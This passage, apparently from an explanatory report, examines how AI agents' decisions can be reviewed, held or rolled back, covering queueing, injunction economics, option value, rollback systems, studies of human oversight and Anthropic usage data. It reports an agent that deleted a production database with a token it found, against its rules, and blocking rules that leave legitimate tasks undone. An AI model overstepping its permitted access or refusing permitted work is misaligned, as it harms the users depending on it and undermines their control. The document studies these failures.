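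Congestion also changes what reviewers choose to check. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer can rationally let through drafts that look fairly safe without opening them. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, when risky drafts became more common, the suspected chance of error at which the reviewer would check a draft rose from 11% to 33%, so checking became more selective when there were more errors to catch. They chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanism, which doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy or trusting machines too much.

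*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing down is safe in a pre-execution hold, where nothing has happened yet, but in a dispute window it adds to T. The framework also suggests planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, which measures r directly.

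### What each design changes

In this example, 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and people contest one in ten of both the right and the wrong decisions. Reviewers leave a fifth of the objections unanswered and decide the rest correctly, so r is again 80%.

| Design | Harm prevented, h = 7 days | Harm prevented, h = 90 days | Effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute window, ruling on day 30 | 0.4% | 6.3% | None |
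| Ruling on day 15 | 1.8% | 7.1% | None |
| 30 more days to file | 0.4% | 8.9% | None |
| Unanswered objection cancels the decision | 0.5% | 7.9% | 2% cancelled |
| Suspension during review | 8% | 8% | 10% delayed by a month |
| Hold, unread action goes ahead | 8% | 8% | All delayed by the hold |
| Hold, unread action is blocked | 98% | 98% | 90% blocked |

The third row assumes that a longer filing period brings in 50% more objections and that rulings come on day 60. The late filers gain something if the half-life is 90 days, but almost nothing if it is 7 days. Giving the institution more time to answer would be a different reform, which might improve r but would lengthen T for everyone.

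Suspending a decision when someone objects makes the half-life irrelevant, if they object before the decision takes effect. It doesn't help the nine in ten people who don't object, so at this contest rate it prevents at most 8% of the harm.

The default when no one responds has a much larger effect in a hold than in a dispute window. In the two rows for holds, reviewers read only one request in ten before time runs out. If unread actions go ahead, the hold stops 8% of wrongful actions. If unread actions are blocked, it stops 98%, but it also stops nine-tenths of the useful work.

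No company would tolerate that for long, so the reviewers would be pressed to clear every request. The same staff would then have three minutes for each request instead of 30, and on the curve used earlier they would catch about 15% of the wrongful actions. That is nearly twice the share caught under the veto rule, but far below the 98% in the table.

### Who pays for the delay when the decision was right

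In an ordinary dispute window, decisions stay in force during the review, so delay mainly harms the people whom the institution has wronged. The institution itself loses little beyond the reviewers' time. Suspending contested decisions shifts some of the burden to the institution, because correct decisions are delayed too. In the example above, people contest 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. Suspending all of them for the month of review protects ten people and delays 90 correct decisions.

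Judges make the same trade-off when they decide on a preliminary injunction, an order that typically keeps things as they are until trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a US appeals court ruling, reduced it to a formula. The judge should grant the order only if

p × H₁ > (1 − p) × H₂

where p is the chance that the person asking for it will win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm to that person if the judge refuses, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge agrees. Posner did not offer it as a new legal standard, only as a summary of what courts already weighed. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, describes the aim of the usual test as minimizing "irreversible judicial error".

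In the example, p is 10%, so a suspension is worthwhile only if a wrongful decision does more than nine times as much irreparable harm as delaying a correct one by a month. Suppose the agency loses $1,000 it can't reclaim for each month that a correct benefit cut is delayed. A one-month suspension is then worthwhile if a wrongful cut does more than $9,000 of damage that back pay won't repair, and the damage from losing a home easily exceeds that. If the review takes six months, the threshold rises to $54,000, which makes suspension harder to justify unless the claimant's losses grow with the delay too. Faster review therefore reduces the loss from suspending correct decisions. Automatic suspension also gives people a reason to contest decisions they know are correct, which lowers p and raises the threshold further.

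The formula counts only harm that a later payment can't repair, and whether a payment can repair it can depend on who owes the money. In the case before Posner, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, which was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. Damages after trial would normally have covered the distributor's loss, but the manufacturer was insolvent, so the distributor might never have collected them. The appeals court treated the harm as irreparable mainly for that reason.

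The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could claim damages if the order turned out to be a mistake. A bond shifts the cost of delay back to the party that asked for the delay. A disabled worker who has just lost his income can't post one, but requiring losing claimants to repay the money has a similar effect.

Sometimes the harm falls on a third party instead of either side. If a credit bureau hid every disputed debt while it checked, a lender unaware of the dispute might grant a loan that goes bad. Posner allows for this by adding this harm to whichever side it belongs on.

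### What it is worth to wait

A pre-execution hold also delays good actions, so it needs its own justification. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) provides one for land development. It considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging when nobody yet knows what the forest will be worth. A preserved forest can still be logged next year, but logging can't be undone, so logging now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Claude Henry made the same argument that year, and economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value.

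A two-period example shows the size of the effect. An AI agent proposes to delete a data archive that costs a company $1,000 a month to store. There is a 20% chance that the company will need the archive next month, in which case not having it would cost $7,000. The company will know by the start of next month whether it needs the archive.

Waiting a month before deciding whether to delete the archive is better on average than deleting it now. Deleting it now saves $2,000 in storage over the two months but has an expected loss of 20% of $7,000, or $1,400, so the net gain over keeping it throughout is $600. If the company waits, there is an 80% probability that it learns it doesn't need the archive, deletes it and saves $1,000. Otherwise it keeps the archive and saves nothing. The average gain from waiting is therefore $800, even though the company pays for the first month's storage.

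A company that ignored the coming news would value waiting at zero. At today's odds, deleting the archive next month would save $1,000 but lose $1,400, so the company would expect to keep it. The whole $800 value of waiting is therefore option value, meaning it comes from being able to act on the news.

Waiting loses its advantage if the company learns nothing new during the month. The company would then have given up $600 for nothing, as happens when no reviewer attends to a hold. Waiting can also cost too much. In this example, immediate deletion is better once storage costs more than about $1,170 a month.

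Economists have argued about how general the result is. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Later papers found exceptions when the decision-maker can choose any amount and benefits don't rise in proportion. Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice. The original result covers deleting a database, which is an all-or-nothing choice, but whether it applies to cutting a borrower's credit limit by some amount is disputed.

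The more serious objection is that waiting can also be irreversible. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) studied the reverse of the forest example, a lake that is slowly filling with pollution. If the authorities do nothing for too long, another species may replace the trout, which may not return even after the water is clean. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if failing to act during it means that acting later could never be worthwhile. In a critical period, acting has the option value, because the authorities can always shut down a treatment plant.

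In this model, if the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag, the prospect of new information can strengthen or weaken the case for acting at once. This result assumes that information arrives whatever the authorities do. If they can learn only by trying something, they have much less reason to wait.

An AI agent that asks permission to copy files off a failing disk is in the same position as the lake authority. The files may be gone by the time the reviewer answers. A rule that holds every action for an hour would be wrong here, because it would risk losing the files to prevent an unwanted copy that someone could delete later.

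Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, takes the objection further, arguing that every delay loses something for good because time runs only one way. If a government postpones drilling for oil by five years, nobody gets that oil when they otherwise would have. Money spent on precautions may also be unrecoverable. In Sunstein's view, people usually face irreversible losses whatever they choose, and have to compare how likely and how large those losses are. He still accepts the basic argument, and Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes paying a premium "to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. But the status quo can't always be frozen, as the lake and the disk show.

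### Asking for help before acting

Learning theorists study whether an agent can ask a person for help less and less often and still stay safe. An agent that learns only by trial faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it can't tell which is which without trying one.

A mentor who shows the agent what to do removes that difficulty but doesn't settle how often the agent must ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, any agent that doesn't ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a medical error. They also found that this result no longer holds if the mentor's way of choosing actions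 is simple enough for a program to learn in a setting without catastrophes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also do their job well. At each step, a standard learning program proposes an action. The agent compares the present situation with earlier ones in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action. If one is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

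They measure success by regret, the total reward the mentor would have earned minus the total the agent earned, with both starting from the same place. The mentor and the agent each follow their own path, so an agent that ends up in Hell can't excuse itself by doing as well as possible there. For a task of N steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly

N^((2d+1)/(2d+2))

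where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so regret and questions per step both fall towards zero as the task gets longer. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown world where some errors are permanent and nobody resets it.

The share of steps in which the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly. Leaving out constants, an agent with d = 1 asks in 10% of steps in a task of 10,000 steps and in 1% in a task of 100 million. With d = 10, it asks in 66% and 43%. At 10,000 actions a day, a rate of 66% produces about 6,600 questions, and the five reviewers in the earlier example can answer 80. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when d is large and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

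The proof doesn't require a competent mentor, because regret measures only how far the agent falls short of the mentor. An agent with a poor mentor can therefore meet the guarantee and still do great damage. If the mentor would have approved deleting a production database, the agent can delete it without increasing its regret.

The proof requires that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor gave advice in situation s′ and the agent follows it in situation s, the added risk must be at most L × (the distance between s and s′), for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same cancer risk. The agent also has to measure these distances perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when it is somewhere new. If it mistakes a production system for a familiar test system, it won't ask the mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues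 acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

Finally, the mentor's answer has to arrive before the agent acts. The proof doesn't include delay, so the effects of late help have to be inferred. If the agent waits while the situation changes, the advice it receives will be out of date. By the similarity assumption, this is tolerable as long as the situation hasn't changed much, which is more likely for an archive than for a car in traffic. If the agent acts before the answer arrives, the advice can help only in similar situations later, and can't bring back a database whose only copy the agent has already deleted.

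## Experiments with software rollback and with human reviewers

A reviewer's late answer can still prevent harm if the agent's software can undo the action or has held back its effects until the answer arrives. Computer scientists have tested both kinds of system on AI agents since 2025. The best can restore files and settings on machines they control, but none can recall an email that someone has read. When the software can only hold an action, the outcome depends on the reviewer, and experiments with human reviewers have had mixed results.

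### Four classes of action

A program can always roll back an agent's memory, but not everything the agent has done to the world. *Revisable by Design* therefore sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

| Class | What can undo the action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing needs undoing | Reading a file, fetching a web page |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, setting a flag |
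| Compensable | A compensating action with an acceptable result | Sending an email (a correction follows), booking a ticket (a cancellation costs a fee) |
| Irreversible | Nothing at acceptable cost | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

The first class covers actions that only read, so "idempotent" is a slightly inaccurate name for it. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a file also meets that definition.

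The same command can also fall into different classes. Deleting a file is irreversible if no copy exists and reversible if the system keeps one. A company can therefore move an action from the fourth class to the second by changing the tool instead of the agent. *Revisable by Design* argues that undoing what the agent has already done can be made easier only by changing the tools or the order of the steps, not by using a better planner or a more capable model.

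Its experiment measures how a late correction affects the quality of the result and how much completed work is discarded. An agent plans an event, arranges a trip or publishes a report, and partway through, the user changes the instructions in a way that conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken. In one run, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The tools were simulated, and a second language model scored each result from 1 to 5. Agents that knew about the change from the start averaged 3.79, and agents that ignored it averaged 1.99. An agent that cancelled everything and started again scored 3.17 and discarded an average of 11.41 completed steps. One that went back only as far as the first conflicting action scored 3.07 and discarded an average of 0.78.

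Going back recovered about 60% to 65% of the loss caused by the late instruction, whichever method the agent used. Some of the loss remained even though a compensating action was available for every action the instruction contradicted.

### Saving the agent and its files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that saves a checkpoint, a state it can return to, each time an AI agent makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the text the agent is working from and the files in its working directory. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The program then restores the text and files from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

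The experiment used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the finished work had to meet all at once. After each submission, a checking program described only the first unmet requirement. A run failed if the agent got stuck on the same requirement five times in a row.

With GPT-5.4, agents that carried on after a failed check completed 62.2% of the 82 tasks. Agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%, avoiding about two-thirds of the failures. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also tried an automatic safety reviewer that rejected actions it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse on the 82 tasks with this reviewer than when it carried on without it.

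One task shows why the exact point of return matters. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, including six that were deliberately broken for use in tests. Because of a wrong setting, the cataloguing program tried to repair those six files and overwrote them. An agent that carried on made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but the run failed because their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch recovered the originals each time but lost its good repairs to the library, and 26 restarts didn't produce a complete result. AgentRewind returned to the moment just before the cataloguing step, so it recovered the six files and kept the repairs.

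The first agent supplied replacement files, a form of compensation, but the task required restoring the originals. The restarts restored the originals but also undid everything done since.

Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| What the program brings back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the agent carries on | 62.2% |
| Files and text, with a note | 87.8% |
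| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Files and text, without a note | 51.2% |
| Text only, with a note | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's text without its files was worse than never rewinding, presumably because the text no longer recorded changes that were still on the disk. Restoring the text is easier than restoring the files, but doing only that can leave an agent confidently wrong about the state of the world.

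The timing of the rewind also seems to matter. When Zhuang and colleagues gave 50 failed runs a second chance, AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when the agent simply carried on. When rewinding was available from the start of a run, AgentRewind avoided two-thirds of failures.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the working directory. It can't undo a request the agent has already sent to another company's service. It avoids sending the request again because it takes the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of rerunning them.

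### Undoing live changes in reverse order

An agent that repairs a cloud service changes machines that customers are using, so restoring one folder isn't enough. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that detect, diagnose and try to fix faults. The program records each change and the state before it. To undo a failed repair, it reverses these changes, starting with the latest.

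The order in which changes are undone matters. If the agent changes a setting from A to B and then from B to C, undoing the latest change first restores A, while undoing the earliest first wrongly leaves the setting at B. Database engineers have used chains of compensating actions, called sagas, since the 1980s.

STRATUS rejects commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The repairing agent can run up to 20 commands as one batch. STRATUS scores the severity of the fault before and after the batch, using a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score rises, it undoes the whole batch; otherwise, it keeps the changes.

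In one illustration, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 to 30. The program undoes the batch and severity returns to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so the program keeps the changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level between batches, but the proof leaves out the worse states within a batch, which they call hidden. Other agents can't see these states, but the service's customers can. If a payment fails while severity is at 30, undoing the batch doesn't recover the sale.

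The proof also assumes that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for application data and for interactions with outside systems.

On 13 repair problems in an emulated cloud, STRATUS solved 9 with the model GPT-4o, and the best of the other agents solved 6. STRATUS's first repair plan worked in 2 cases. Retrying without undoing the failed attempt raised that only to 3, because each failure tended to leave the system harder to repair. Undoing each failed attempt before retrying raised it to 9.

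STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds per problem, against 223 for its closest rival, and the difference of about ten minutes is a long time in an outage. On a second set of 18 problems, it solved half, while the comparison agent solved fewer than one in ten. But in eight of the problems, STRATUS restarted the failing parts one by one, which worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart. Restarting would not fix a misconfigured service or a defective disk.

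### Holding effects until someone approves them

Checkpoints and compensating actions deal with what an agent has already done. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a pre-execution hold, and applies it to a whole task rather than a single action. When the agent edits or deletes files, the changes go into a shadow copy that the agent reads as if it were the real files but nobody else can see. Messages and requests to outside services, such as payments, wait in an outbox. Once the agent has finished, the program checks the files and the outbox together. It then applies the changes and sends what is in the outbox, asks a person to approve everything, or discards it all.

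Checking all the steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a message to its colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may now contain the key. Cordon records which results came from which, so it can trace the message back to the log containing the key.

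The main test used 45 risky tasks, from coding to customer support. A plain agent carried out the harmful step in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text and restrictions on what commands can touch, stopped 14 of these steps before they took effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. In one task, a helper script quietly added a line to a file that configures remote logins. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files inside a folder the agent was allowed to change.

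Cordon's perfect score is limited evidence because such tests define a violation by Cordon's own rules about what may take effect. The rival defences were also simplified versions rather than finished products.

Stopping an action for review also doesn't prevent it unless the reviewer rejects it. In the tests, a fixed policy answered the approval requests. When it approved everything, it answered 45 requests, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When it rejected risky actions, it answered 36 requests, and the average task took 23.6 seconds because rejection cut many tasks short. The timings imply that the agent waited only about 12 seconds per task for approval under the first policy, and a human reviewer who is away would take longer to respond.

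All 45 tasks were designed to be risky, so these counts don't show how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work. On subsets of two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents with Cordon did as well as agents without it (90% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other).

A separate test compared ways of undoing a failed step. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task in all 15 trials. The usual commands of Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't resume in any trial. After a more thorough Git clean-up, it could resume in 12 of the 15. The clean-up failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully track. The folder would have looked restored to anyone who compared only the files' contents.

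Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record that it went out and help someone send a correction. It also can't undo the work of tools whose side effects it doesn't detect.

### Effects that no system can call back

All three systems have the same limit. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents that keep information from one session to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Even that figure overstates the field's progress, because it combines three abilities: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for the finished steps of a half-completed task, and undoing an effect outside the agent's own system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last ability the most important and the rarest.

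If external effects can't be undone, a program could refuse to cause them. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an expert lists which of an agent's tools can reverse which others, and a program scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that can be compensated for with some loss scores lower, and one that is irreversible or has effects outside the system scores 0. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

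One experiment blocked irreversible actions by six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, while the strongest model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One model's score on shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A capable agent probably makes few bad bookings for the block to prevent, and the block makes it fail every task that requires an irreversible step.

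As Kang and colleagues point out, though, the scores count finished tasks, not harm. If the program stopped an agent from cancelling the wrong passenger's flight and the task then went unfinished, the score would be the same as if nothing useful had happened. The experiment therefore gives a better idea of how many tasks blanket refusal leaves unfinished than of how much harm it prevents.

### Robots that call for a person

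An agent can call a person when it gets stuck, instead of blocking an action. *When to Ask for Help* tested this on simulated robots in 2022 with a method called PAINT. The robot learns to recognise states it can't leave on its own, such as when it has dropped a peg off the table. It asks for help when it estimates a less than 50% chance that its current state is reversible. A person then puts everything back and tells the robot which of its recent states were reversible.

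Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find that first state. The person checks the midpoint of the recording, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the first irreversible state, and so on. About 15 answers are enough for a stretch of 25,000 steps.

A robot arm learning to place a mug on a table requested 80 interventions during training, and one learning to insert a peg requested 124. This was about one per 25,000 steps, and up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed. The requests became less frequent as training went on. A simulated running robot, which could flip onto its back, needed about 750 interventions.

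PAINT works because the damage is easy to repair. The robot calls for help after the peg has fallen, and someone picks it up. The robot is asking a person to undo the damage rather than holding an action for review before executing it, so this kind of call would be useless to an agent that had just made a payment it couldn't reclaim.

The robot's estimates of what is irreversible also depended on its task. In a maze with trenches, it correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible but marked nearly everywhere else as irreversible, including places it could have left. This did no harm in the maze and even reduced wandering, but a reviewer who used the same estimates to decide which requests to open would get many false alarms. The opposite error can occur if a robot meets no irreversible states until late in its training. It may then fail to detect that it is stuck and call for help late.

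### What people notice when they check an agent

Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web and handles files for its user, asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, that used Magentic-UI to examine how well people check such an agent.

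In the first experiment, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once during a one-hour session. They could read the agent's log, look at screenshots, change its plan and try again. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 still ended with a wrong result.

The error rate varied a lot between tasks. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong. In that case, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. Ten of twelve attempts went wrong when the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. When the task was to collect recipes from a website, most wrong results occurred because the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen.

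These figures show that people with full access to the agent's steps can overlook mistakes that are visible on the screen. They aren't a catch rate, because some of the agent's answers may have been right from the start and participants could run a task more than once.

Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which is how a review window is meant to work. They found returning tiresome because the log was long and repetitive. One said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back". Time away from the task used up part of the review window, and the reviewer then had to work out again what the agent had been doing.

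*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because checking only the final output misses some errors. But in the second of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a sensible-looking process reassured some participants even when one of its steps had failed. Participants judged whether a finished answer was correct, using three different summaries of the agent's work. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a summary built around the requirements of the task. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way.

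In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary between people), but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, too small a gain to mean much with only 12 people. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. Faster checking helps in a short hold, because the reviewer may otherwise run out of time. But a reviewer who is confident in a wrong answer has less reason to ask a colleague for a second look.

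### Deference to the machine, and designs that reduce it

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Such a team can fail because people accept bad advice, which in a review window lets wrongful decisions stand, or because they overrule good advice and so overturn correct decisions.

How carefully reviewers check depends partly on how many errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with language models as the reviewers, so its numbers are not evidence about people. Each reviewer could look up the figures in a draft before passing it on to a client, and 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewers knew this, all 40 looked something up and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and a wrong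 figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases.

The misled reviewers were no worse at recognising an error. Across the whole experiment, every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure corrected it, so errors got through only when the reviewer hadn't looked up such a line. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an expected 135 minutes of repairs later.

This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts for an overloaded office, where reviewers stop opening drafts that look safe. It also suggests that telling reviewers a system is "97% accurate" could do harm if the figure is wrong for the cases in front of them. Errors that really are rare bring a separate problem, because people in visual search experiments miss more targets when targets are rare. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that its experiment doesn't cover this effect.

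Better tools can help human reviewers, at least when the task has clear criteria. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with debt lawsuits in which a court can rule against defendants for not responding. A court reviewer who checks the creditor's papers may be the only protection against an invalid claim. The study compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant on requirements such as whether the debtor had agreed to the debt and whether the creditor could prove it owned the debt.

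Across 204 cases, reviewers with the assistant were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time, although the time savings for those two requirements were not statistically clear. For the most serious defects, which should lead the court to reject a case, correct rejections of invalid cases and correct acceptances of valid ones each rose by 9 percentage points. For defects that should reduce the amount owed, correct rejections rose by 33 points.

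Reviewers rejected more of the invalid cases and fewer of the valid ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of both. If they had simply deferred to the assistant, their accuracy would have depended entirely on the assistant's.

This is good evidence that AI can support review, but the reviewers were using it to check a creditor's claim. When they have to check an AI agent instead, an assistant built on a similar model may miss the same errors the agent does.

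There is less evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants juggle three tasks, but they didn't vary the time allowed, and three tasks are far fewer than a queue of two hundred requests. So the curve used earlier for how many errors hurried reviewers catch is still an assumption.

### From the laboratory to people's lives

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on human oversight of AI is conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, which use stand-ins for the outcomes that matter. The software experiments have the same limitation, since they count completed tasks, intercepted actions and files that match the originals. These counts are sound measures of whether a program can return a system to its earlier state within a given number of steps or milliseconds, and STRATUS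 and AgentRewind do this well on the machines they control.

An experiment would count a participant's wrong price for aquarium passes and an official's similar oversight in checking a benefit cut as one missed error each, even though the participant lost nothing and the official's mistake may leave a family without rent money. No one in these studies had to notice a decision made about them, find out how to object, or live with the decision in the meantime. Those steps failed for James Chilicky, who learned in hospital that he had lost his disability benefits.

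## Usage logs and accidents of deployed AI agents

Deployed AI agents work on live data, so their mistakes affect real people. Usage logs give a rough idea of how often agents take irreversible actions and how closely people watch the agents. Accident reports show how soon someone noticed a mistake and whether a copy of the data survived.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers agents that thousands of customers built on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude classify each call in a random sample of 998,481. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted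 permissions.

A share of 0.8% is about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. This percentage also understates how often a task includes an irreversible action. If an agent makes 100 calls in a task and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, there is a 55% chance that at least one is. The true figure is probably lower because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain tasks. For example, an agent that answers customers sends many emails, while one that tidies code may send none. Anthropic could not calculate the true figure because it had no reliable way to group its customers' calls into tasks.

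Most of the 8,000 actions were presumably intended. The 0.8% therefore indicates how often a later review would come too late if the action were wrong, but does not measure how often actions were wrong.

Claude could see the conversation up to each call but often not the customer's wider system, so it couldn't always tell whether another copy of a deleted file existed. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Some of the riskiest calls appeared to be security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real.

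The 27% of calls with no sign of a person could in principle include all of the irreversible ones, so the overall share doesn't show whether people were involved in those. People were involved in 67% of calls for highly complex goals, compared with 87% for minimal ones such as editing a line of code.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work and often keep earlier versions. The share of irreversible actions could be quite different in sales or medicine. The data also come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and use has grown since. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

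### Watching instead of approving

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

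Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but few interruptions seem to have been attempts to prevent damage. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering.

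The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. As in Plaut and colleagues' work on asking for help, this protects the user only if the agent recognises when it is in danger of causing harm. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

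Anthropic, which sells these agents, argues that rules should require that people be able to monitor an agent and intervene, but not that they approve every action. This seems reasonable for work that takes several minutes and can be redone. It offers little protection against a single command that finishes in seconds, like the one that lost PocketOS its database.

### The PocketOS deletion

The accident happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day, Crane writes that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and refers to 23 April as the day before the accident.

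According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes, it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion required an access token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The deleted volume held the production database, which customers were using.

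The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause, but the deletion shows that the written rule didn't stop the agent. Crane concluded that the limits have to be built into the tokens and the host's software. He proposed that deletions require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person.

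Crane discovered the loss almost at once and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime, he restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

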